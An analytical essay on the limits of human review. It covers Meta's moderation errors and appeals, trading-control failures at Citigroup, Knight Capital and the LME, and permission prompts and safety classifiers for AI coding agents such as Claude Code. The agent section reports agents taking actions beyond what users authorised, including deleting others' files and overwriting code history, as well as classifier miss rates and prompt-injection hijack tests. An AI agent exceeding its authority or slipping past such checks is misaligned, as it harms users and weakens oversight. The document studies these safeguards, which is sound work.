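Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines a false positive as a permitted post that Meta's systems or reviewers removed. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives more revealing figures from the same report: precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and Meta estimated at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook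 and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months.

These figures are consistent. The 0.1% is close to a wrongful block rate for all posts, and it is low partly because Meta removes less than 1% of posts. Roughly one in ten of the posts it removes should have stayed up.

Facebook's automated systems had a precision of 96% in the European report, compared with a little over 90% for all removals worldwide. The comparison is weak because the two figures cover different regions and periods, but it might mean that human moderators are wrong more often, perhaps because they get harder cases.

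In November 2026, Meta said that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). If people were wrong on 10% of posts, the AI would be wrong on 8.7%. Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both accounts could be true if the AI does better on the many easy posts and worse on the few that depend on context. Some of those harder posts matter a great deal. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta blamed errors in its systems for restrictions that autumn on Lula's campaign in Brazil, an American protest coalition and a Senate candidate in Florida.

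### Agreement with the rulebook

Meta estimates precision by taking a sample of the posts it has acted on and labeling each one again as violating or not. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta staff, points out that the people who produce such figures share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are checking. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with the platform's policy as its own auditors read it. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 were based on platforms' own terms, not on reports of illegal content.

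A moderator who deletes every post with a highlighted word would get a perfect score from an auditor following the same instruction, even if one of those posts came from a victim quoting abuse they had received. A moderator could also meet a 95% accuracy target by approving everything if fewer than 5% of the posts in the queue broke the rules.

A case from the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up to review its decisions independently, shows how reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Nearly 40 moderators found no violation in a cartoon video of a piper driving rats out of the Croatian town of Knin. In 2022 the Board decided that it was hate speech, because the rats stood for the ethnic Serbs who fled the area when the Croatian army took it in 1995. A moderator who did not know this history could have missed the problem even with unlimited time. But the Board also thought that the moderators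 had been looking for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats, so they may have misread the rule too.

In the other case, from 2021, an Indigenous artist posted a work whose title included "Kill the Indian", a slogan from the era of forced assimilation. A classifier flagged the post, a moderator removed it as hate speech, and a second moderator rejected the appeal. The post explained that the work was a protest, so here the moderators had the context they needed, and more time to read it might have helped.

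### What appeals can show

The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the Digital Services Act's first two years. People choose whether to appeal, so the share of all moderation decisions that were wrong may differ from 30%.

The reversal rate, which is the share of appealed removals that a platform overturns, can change even when moderators make the same number of errors. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the 100 users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and the platform restores all 50 of their posts. If 5% of the other 900 users also appeal, without success, the reversal rate is 53%. If 20% of them appeal, it is 22%.

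Agarwal and colleagues show that reversals can still set a minimum for the error rate. If D is the number of removals, R the number that the platform later reverses, and ε the share of reversals that do not correct a real error, then

share of removals that were wrong ≥ (1 − ε) × R/D

If every reversal was justified, 47,000 reversals out of one million removals mean that at least 4.7% of removals were wrong. If the platform had set a limit of 3%, it exceeded that limit unless more than 36% of the reversals were goodwill gestures or mistakes. Wrongful removals that users never appeal can only push the true rate above this minimum. In the example with 1,000 removals, the minimum would be 5%, half of the true rate.

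The method counts a reversal only if the second reviewer had the same evidence and applied the same standard. An author who explains on appeal that they were quoting someone else has supplied new evidence, so the first moderator may have judged correctly from what was visible. Platforms could learn a lot by counting the two kinds of reversal separately, because reversals on the same evidence suggest haste or poor judgment, while reversals after an explanation suggest the moderator lacked context.

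Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year in which the centre examined the content in 2,907 disputes and overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions:

| Platform's decision | Overturned after review |
|---|---|
| Removed a post | 52% |
| Left up a reported post | 63% |
| Left up a post reported as hate speech | 70% |
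| Suspended an account | 35% |

The centre judges each case mainly by the platform's own policies, so these disagreements are not simply about what the rules should be. But users chose which disputes to bring, so the figures are no better a guide to ordinary decisions than internal appeals are.

The centre took 65 days on average, which should be enough for a careful decision. In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not provide the content, so the centre found for the user by default without reviewing the platform's decision. Counting those cases would raise the overturn rate to 88%.

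### Waiting time and reading time

The argument for fast review is that harm spreads while a post stays up. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) found that Facebook took a median of 21 hours to remove posts, and that removal prevented only 21.2% of their expected engagement.

As a rough model, suppose new engagement with a post halves at regular intervals. If removing the post after 21 hours prevents 21.2% of its total engagement, that interval is about nine and a half hours. Removing the post after six hours would then prevent 64%, and removing it after one hour would prevent 93%.

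On this model, most of the harm happens while a post waits for review, rather than while a moderator reads it. If a moderator opened a post an hour after it appeared and spent five minutes on it instead of 20 seconds, the post would receive only about another half a percentage point of its total engagement before the decision. Live-streamed attacks are an exception, because most of the harm may occur in those minutes. But spending five minutes on every post would hold up the whole queue, and 1,500 posts would take one moderator 125 hours. Platforms therefore have a good reason to keep the average review short, but much less reason to limit the time for a particular hard post. Showing a post to fewer people while it waits also makes a slow decision less harmful, though it reduces the reach of some authors who have broken no rule.

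The argument for slow review is that the same words or images can mean different things in different places. HIIG's example is a hand gesture that signals approval in some countries but is offensive in Brazil. The moderators in Chatterjee and colleagues' study were in India but judged posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East. In Blackwell's workshops, 33 people who work on content moderation agreed that good moderation takes context into account. Finding out what a phrase means locally, or reading the replies above a post, can easily take more than 19 seconds. It may not settle the matter, since HIIG notes that even people cannot always interpret such nuances clearly.

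There is little public evidence on whether specialists with more time make fewer errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) describes efforts to reduce wrongful removals by making better use of Dynamic Multi Review, a system that gives some posts additional reviews. Extra reviewers, like a second controller at a handoff, help most when their mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. But reviewers who lack the same knowledge or read a rule the same way tend to make the same mistakes, as the moderators of the Knin cartoon did.

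Appeals Centre Europe's results do not settle whether extra time improves decisions, because its reviewers also differ from ordinary moderators in their independence and in how their cases are selected. A fairer test would randomly give moderators either 20 seconds or three minutes to judge the same posts, with or without the surrounding conversation, and compare their decisions with those of people who know the language and the place. If extra time helped only the moderators who could see the conversation, lowering the quota would achieve little unless the software also showed the conversation.

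## Citigroup's mistaken sale of May 2022

Shortly before 9 a.m. on May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker tried to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. Automatic limits stopped most of it, but the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest. Share prices in several European countries dropped for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined it £61.6 million in total. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give an almost minute-by-minute account.

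### A check that repeated the mistake

A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, which would leave Citigroup exposed to falling share prices. To offset part of that exposure, a trader planned to sell a basket of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for working out the basket was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order system, using a pre-loaded European index.

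PTE accepted a basket's size in either of two fields, one for its dollar value and one for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order was more than 7,600 times too large.

The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value, which PTE calculates by multiplying the number of units by the previous day's closing price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader looked only at this one.

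Without a price, the field could only repeat the number from the units field, with a minus sign added. It would have matched any number typed there, so the match was no evidence that the order was right. If the field had been blank, the trader would probably have looked for the total elsewhere.

### 711 warnings in one box

At 08:56, PTE opened a box headed "Trade Limit Warning" with 711 messages. According to the PRA, 65 of them concerned hard blocks, which cancel the order, and the rest concerned soft blocks, which warn the trader but let them proceed.

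The box showed only 18 messages at a time, and the trader did not have to scroll down before choosing between "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings". The trader overrode the soft warnings. The hard blocks cancelled 58 of the basket's 349 orders, and the other 291 went ahead.

Reading every message would have meant scrolling through 40 screens. At two seconds a message, that takes nearly 24 minutes. Even then the trader would not have found the total. PTE did have a soft block for baskets worth over $100 million, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price, read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". (The wave notional is the basket's total value.)

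However, reading a single message might have been enough to reveal the mistake. Most of the soft warnings were about individual orders worth over $50 million or larger than 30% of the stock's usual daily trading volume. The orders in the intended $58 million basket would have averaged about $166,000, and one order of over $50 million would have used up nearly all of the basket's value.

A second box, "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed the number of remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

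The first box appeared at 08:56 and the trading algorithm started at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on both boxes. The second box showed the correct total, so the trader had the information and needed only a moment to read it. Habit therefore seems a more likely reason than haste for accepting the second box. After a smaller incident on the same desk in 2020, a trader said that the warning box often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Only 18 lines were visible, so a list of 711 warnings also looks much like a list of 20. But the regulators do not report why the trader clicked "OK", so habit is an inference.

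### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

The FCA traced the orders through the firm's systems:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
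| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks stopped orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which made up more than half of the total value. But $2 billion was about 12,000 times the average order the trader had intended, so an order could be far too large and still pass.

The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads a sale over the day in small pieces, so it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in 14 minutes. Traders use such algorithms to get close to the day's average price, but here the slow pace also gave the firm time to react.

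Four automatic controls suspended orders during those minutes. One halted sales of a share once its price had moved 15% since the order arrived, and it stopped only eight orders. The limit had been 5% until March 2020, when staff raised it because the pandemic had made prices more volatile. Nobody reviewed it again until after the mistaken sale.

### Two teams that missed it

A specialist desk usually monitored the orders of Citigroup's own traders. It was understaffed, with one post vacant for a year, and that morning it had no cover because of scheduled leave. At 08:48 it handed its duties to a desk that normally monitored clients' orders. Eight minutes later, that desk's monitoring system received 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. The system also showed that all the orders came from one trader. The person covering did not escalate the alerts or the suspensions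 that followed.

Meanwhile, the mistake had made the covering desk busier, because clients were asking about the falling market. Its staff were also calling other trading desks and searching the news for a cause. They learned that Citigroup was involved only after the trader had cancelled the order. Unlike in many of the air traffic cases, the regulators did not blame a poor handoff briefing. The information was on the desk's own system, but its staff did not usually monitor suspensions of internal orders.

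Another team monitored trading across the firm for signs of a disorderly market. Its software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk about the problem at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

Filtering made monitors more useful in some hospitals, but this filter hid the scale of the problem. A team that might dismiss eight suspensions as a minor fault would find 234 within a few minutes hard to ignore. Software could have combined them into one alert that gave their number and total value. Delay was also a problem, since the team took about half an hour to report even the eight alerts it received.

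### What the trader saw at 09:07

At 09:07, the trader opened a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The trader expected a long position of $1.075 billion, which would gain value if share prices rose. The system instead showed a short position of $800 million, which would lose value if they rose. The short position was mostly in European shares and was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

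These figures suggest that the client's trade was not yet in the risk system. Selling $1.4 billion of shares could not have turned a long position of $1.075 billion into a short one of $800 million. If the client's trade was missing, the firm had sold about $800 million by 09:07 and sold another $600 million while the trader was finding and cancelling the order. In that case, over 40% of the sale came after the trader had noticed something wrong, and a quicker way to cancel would have prevented much of that later selling.

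The risk system could reveal the typing mistake because it calculated the position from trades the firm had made, whereas the value field in PTE depended on the mistaken entry. The trader also had a specific figure in mind before looking at the risk system, which may have helped in the same way as answering before seeing a machine's advice.

But an accurate figure was not enough, since the confirmation box also showed one. The trader had opened the risk system to check something, whereas the confirmation box was the last step in placing an order. A better confirmation box might hide the calculated total, ask the trader to retype the intended value, and block the order if the typed value didn't match the total. This would have stopped a trader who typed $58 million from approving a $196 billion order. Traders might learn to copy the figure from another part of the screen, so a firm would need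 to test this design before relying on it.

The check at 09:07 was also partly luck, because the trader was looking for a possible mistake by a colleague. By then the algorithm had been selling for ten minutes. Checking trades after they are made can limit a loss, but preventing one requires a check before trading starts.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, a software fault at the American broker Knight Capital led to a loss of more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. The eighth still had an old function called Power Peg, which a new type of order activated by accident. Power Peg was supposed to stop buying or selling once it had filled a customer's order,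 but a software change in 2005 had disconnected the part that counted how much had been filled. The server therefore kept sending orders, and 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the problem, with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. The Citigroup trader saw a warning and overrode it, whereas nobody at Knight had the job of reading the messages, so there was no escalation review.

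Knight's staff could also see the results. When the market opened, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system could not match to customers' orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not show the limit or alert staff when positions exceeded it. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account combined positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where they came from. Citigroup's trader, by contrast, had placed the faulty order and knew where to look for it.

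The SEC found that one attempt to fix the problem made it worse. While the faulty server was still sending orders, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The problem was that one server had missed the update, though undoing the latest change is a sensible first response when software fails after an update. The SEC's order does not give the time of this step or its share of the loss, so we cannot tell how much damage it did.

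Staff could have stopped the faulty trading by disconnecting the system from the market, even without knowing the cause. That would also have interrupted legitimate customer orders, and Knight had no clear guidance on when to do it. With such guidance, staff would have needed to recognise only that something was badly wrong, which they could already see from the positions.

According to the PRA, Citigroup had a smaller case of harmful intervention in 2018. A trader entered matching orders to buy and sell 3.5 million shares, and the exchange rejected both as too large. The desk handling rejections noticed only the buy order, split it in two and resubmitted the first part. The purchase pushed up the price and cost the firm $2.7 million. More time might not have helped, because neither the trader nor the monitoring system had alerted the desk that the two orders belonged together.

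### Hard blocks and discretion

Within 11 days of the mistaken sale, Citigroup had changed four limits:

| What the limit applied to | On May 2, 2022 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of a basket | Soft block at $100 million | Hard block at $4 billion |
| Value of one order | Hard block at $2 billion | Hard block at $250 million |
| One order as a share of average daily trading | Soft block at 30% | Hard block at 95% |
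| Price move that suspends an order | 15% | 5% |

The FCA concluded that a hard block on either the basket's total value or the size of its orders relative to daily trading would have stopped the entire sale. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on basket value since 2013.

A $4 billion limit catches only very large mistakes. It is 69 times the value of the basket the trader intended, so an order with an accidental extra zero, worth $580 million, would still pass. The trader or another limit would have to catch that mistake.

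A limit this high should rarely stop a legitimate trade, and when it does, the firm can split the basket or have someone other than the trader approve a change. If each delay cost $20,000, the firm could delay 2,400 legitimate baskets before the total matched its $48 million loss, which excludes the harm to other investors. The closer the limit is to the size of ordinary baskets, the more often it delays them and the more reason staff have to loosen it.

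How well a hard limit works also depends on who can change it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of Citigroup changed a maximum-value limit in a price-quoting system about 985 times. They did not have the required approval and did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but the episode shows that people can bypass a hard limit by raising it, without using an override.

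Something similar happened on the London Metal Exchange in March 2022, when the price of nickel was rising at record speed. The exchange's price bands rejected orders too far from a reference price. Overnight on March 8, traders complained to the exchange's small Hong Kong team that the bands were blocking genuine trades. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), the team switched off the bands for nickel at 4:49 a.m. London time. The bands had been limiting the price's movement to $6,000 an hour. The price then rose from $60,000 a tonne to $101,365 in 79 minutes.

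The team was doing what the exchange had trained it to do. Its job was to let genuine trades through, and colleagues in London had suspended the bands several times the day before. Senior managers had discussed closing the nickel market if prices kept rising, but nobody told the team or asked it to call them. The team emailed reports of the price rises to addresses that nobody monitored at night. A board member who woke at about 5:30 saw the price on a phone app. The exchange closed the nickel market at 8:15 and later cancelled that morning's trades.

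The people with the authority to close the market did not know that staff had turned off its automatic protection, and those staff were unaware of how worried their managers were. A rule that only a senior manager could suspend the bands would have made the two groups talk, but it might also have delayed genuine trades while staff reached the manager.

Keeping the bands on might not have prevented the crisis. The FCA found that large positions held outside the exchange were the main cause of the price swings. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025) quotes the exchange's reply that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the disorder. The exchange has nevertheless added a 15% limit on daily price changes.

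A hard block is most justified when no legitimate action could exceed the limit. A $444 billion basket was certainly a mistake, so letting the trader decide had no benefit. An extreme nickel price might reflect a real shortage or a market that had stopped working properly, and a fixed limit cannot distinguish the two. Someone with the authority and the relevant information then has to decide whether to keep, widen or remove the limit.

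In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published guidance that makes hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. In an earlier review, ESMA found that most investment firms had controls on orders before they reached the market, but that firms implemented and governed them differently and not always robustly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025).

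### How often do warnings work?

The Citigroup and Knight cases are public because the controls failed and regulators investigated. If a trader reads a warning, notices an extra zero and cancels the order, there is no loss to investigate. The two cases therefore cannot show how often traders respond well to warnings.

This selection also makes checks on results look better relative to warnings, because an order can cause a loss only after it gets past any warnings. The same bias affects two other Citigroup incidents that the PRA describes. In November 2020, a trader closed a warning about price limits and discovered the problem only when the orders took unusually long to complete. In May 2021, an exchange noticed that Citigroup was sending it about 600 orders a second for one share, after a software bug had disabled the firm's own controls. Warnings may have stopped many more incidents.

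Routine records could show how often soft warnings appear, how often traders cancel or correct an order in response, and how many overrides are appropriate. Hospitals have studied drug warnings in this way, but the regulators' accounts of Citigroup contain no such figures. In August 2020, the firm's internal auditors found that managers of its European share-trading business did not monitor whether traders' overrides were appropriate, including overrides in PTE. Another internal review reported in October that managers were not monitoring overrides, so the firm knew of the gap at least 18 months before the mistaken sale.

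A simple log of how long traders spent on each warning, and of later cancellations, could have helped the firm find warnings to remove. The firm could also have planted wrong totals in a training version of PTE, where a missed error would not reach the market, to test whether traders would notice a serious mistake among the other warnings.

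## Approval prompts for AI coding agents

An AI coding agent carries out a programming task by proposing actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and using each result to choose the next. Some commands could delete a database or publish private code, so many agents ask the user for permission first. A programmer may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day and can approve a dangerous command without reading it, much as the Citigroup trader overrode hundreds of warnings with one click.

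The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, the AI company that makes a coding agent called Claude Code.

### From manual prompts to auto mode

In manual mode, Claude Code can read files freely but asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user sees the proposed action and can approve it, refuse it or tell the software to stop asking about similar ones. Unlike an alert about two converging aircraft, the prompt has no deadline, because the action waits until the user answers, and the pressure to hurry comes from the user's wish to get on with the work.

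Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions. Anthropic's March 2026 post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes how it works. Reading and searching need no check. Neither do edits to files in the project folder, because programmers can review those later. Everything else goes to the classifier, which first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews it again, reasoning in text before it decides. If the action is still blocked, Claude receives a message saying so and looks for another way to do the task.

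The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of most files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the contents because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. The classifier therefore lacks some context. If a user says "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel a specific job number, the classifier cannot determine whether Claude looked the number up or made it up.

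On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. By mid-November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### What a 97% approval rate means

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Anthropic thinks this contrast suggests that many people approve the prompts by reflex.

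Users may well approve prompts without careful review, but careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if dangerous prompts are rare. Refusals fell from 7% to 3%, perhaps because approving became more of a habit or because newer models propose fewer unwanted actions. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure.

Users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which is also how they ask for changes, so many of the 39% probably wanted a different design and had not spotted a danger. Still, users who ask for changes have usually read at least some of the plan.

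Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let it run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Some prompts are also hard to judge however carefully the user reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

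### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's August post also reports a controlled trial. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

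The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that 800 commands got past only the tester and six got past only the classifier, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

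The testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. They caught six, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This looks like fatigue, though Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the timing. The testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

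Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains few of the misses. If everyone had done as well as the early testers, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 874. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving from their ordinary work, and others may have read the command without understanding it. The low-prevalence effect may also have contributed, since each session contained only one dangerous prompt. Anthropic does not report how long testers looked at the prompt or what they thought the command did, so the trial cannot separate these explanations. It also does not mention whether testers had a deadline.

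### How far the trial reaches

The testers' own work was not at risk. A programmer might look harder at a command that would delete their own work, and would be more likely to know that a particular folder matters. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Their experience is also unclear. They are "professional testers" in Anthropic's text but "paid developers" in the chart's caption, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

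Anthropic sells Claude Code and commissioned the trial, so it had an interest in the result. But a gap of 800 to six is too wide for modest flaws in the study to reverse. The classifier almost certainly catches more of the obviously dangerous commands than people like these testers do.

We can't tell whether it makes better decisions overall, because the August post doesn't say how often either side wrongly blocked harmless commands. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, as Claude Code users in general seem to, their d' would be about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing, and their threshold for refusing would be very high. With the same d' and a lower threshold, they could have caught nearly half of the dangerous commands, but they would also have refused a fifth of the harmless ones.

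The classifier's d' also depends on both its catch rate and its wrongful block rate. An 89% catch rate would give a d' of about 3.9 if the wrongful block rate were 0.4%, but about 1.5 if it were 40%.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A language model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live business database. Actions at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

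These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose both modes cause serious harm in 10 of every 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flag all 10. If they also flag 149 harmless sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and 407 in auto mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

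The manual and auto mode sessions may also have involved different work. Auto mode was still optional, and in March Anthropic had warned that it was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of its customers' experience, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live systems. If many users did the same, the manual sessions had more opportunities for production-level harm. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more time to do damage in each one.

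### The classifier's own errors

According to the March post, an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 8% to 30%. Some of the 52 were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so a person could catch at least those.

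In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For instance, a user might ask Claude to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat that as permission to overwrite the change's history.

Designers can partly choose how to balance missing harmful actions against blocking ordinary ones. The quick first check alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second check nearly eliminated the wrongful blocks but let more harmful actions through.

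If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. Mistakes alone could therefore explain Gusto's finding that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful.

Researchers outside Anthropic have tested harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the limits were not. The system as a whole let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because over a third of all the actions were file edits that the classifier never checked. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same 128 tasks with a later version of Claude Code:

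| Test of the classifier | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real work by employees | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier checked | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, same actions with the limits stated | 8% | 2% |

In Ji and colleagues' test, the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones, so it did not distinguish between them. In the second test, the difference could have been due to chance. The classifier was also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

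The main problem was missing information. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but did not say whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the permission checker approved. Yang and colleagues also tested two other companies' agents. The three agents proposed 143 unauthorised actions, of which 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A stronger model could not have known those rules, but the user who made the request might have, which is a good reason to ask a person about such actions. The testers in Anthropic's trial did not have this advantage because they were working on someone else's project.

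The classifier has done better against deliberate attacks. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, it missed 12% of them before Anthropic made improvements and 7% afterward. In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions failed in auto mode. But such attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without any safeguards, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Willison, a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation that it resists such attacks.

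### When a person sees only flagged actions

A manual prompt differs from the usual escalation review because no monitor has flagged the action as doubtful. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. A person who checks them all would see one harmful action in every thousand. A classifier with the error rates from the March post would flag about 48 actions, eight of them harmful. A person could review those 48 in about four hours at five minutes each, and one in six would be harmful.

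Auto mode blocks the action in those 48 cases without first asking the user. Claude usually tries something else, and the user gets a notification and can retry the blocked action from a list. Auto mode pauses and starts asking the user again only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. It resumes if the user approves the prompted action. If a run has no user to ask, the blocked action does not go ahead and Claude keeps working, according to the current documentation. In March, Anthropic said that auto mode ended such runs.

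After repeated blocks, it is difficult for a user to decide whether to approve an action. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, which is a reason to approve. But they could also mean that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous. The user can also stop the interruptions with one click. Anthropic publishes approval rates for ordinary prompts but not for prompts that follow repeated blocks, and nobody else appears to have measured how good these decisions are.

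AI companies also monitor the agents that their own staff use. Another model reads records of the agents' work, and human reviewers examine what it flags, often after the agent has acted. No company appears to have published how often those reviewers were right or how long they took.

The closest experiment involved people who were not programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on all 18 actions. For another group, an AI model allowed eight of the necessary actions and left the other 10 actions for the participants to decide.

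| | Saw every action | Saw escalated actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that went beyond the task | 39% | 70% |
| Excessive actions approved | 40% | 46% |
| Necessary actions refused, of those shown | 6% | 11% |
| Average time per prompt | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |

The second group made fewer decisions and took longer over each, but did not decide better. The prompts described the actions in the same way for both groups, so participants probably learned little about why the model had escalated an action. The three necessary actions that the model escalated may also have been harder to judge than the eight it allowed.

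Some of the "excessive" actions may have been welcome. Over 80% of people in each group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and few would consider such a call harmful. With that call excluded, the approval rates for excessive actions were 32% and 40%. Excessive actions were also common in both groups, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the base rate rises from one in a thousand to one in six.

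### Prompts that show the consequences

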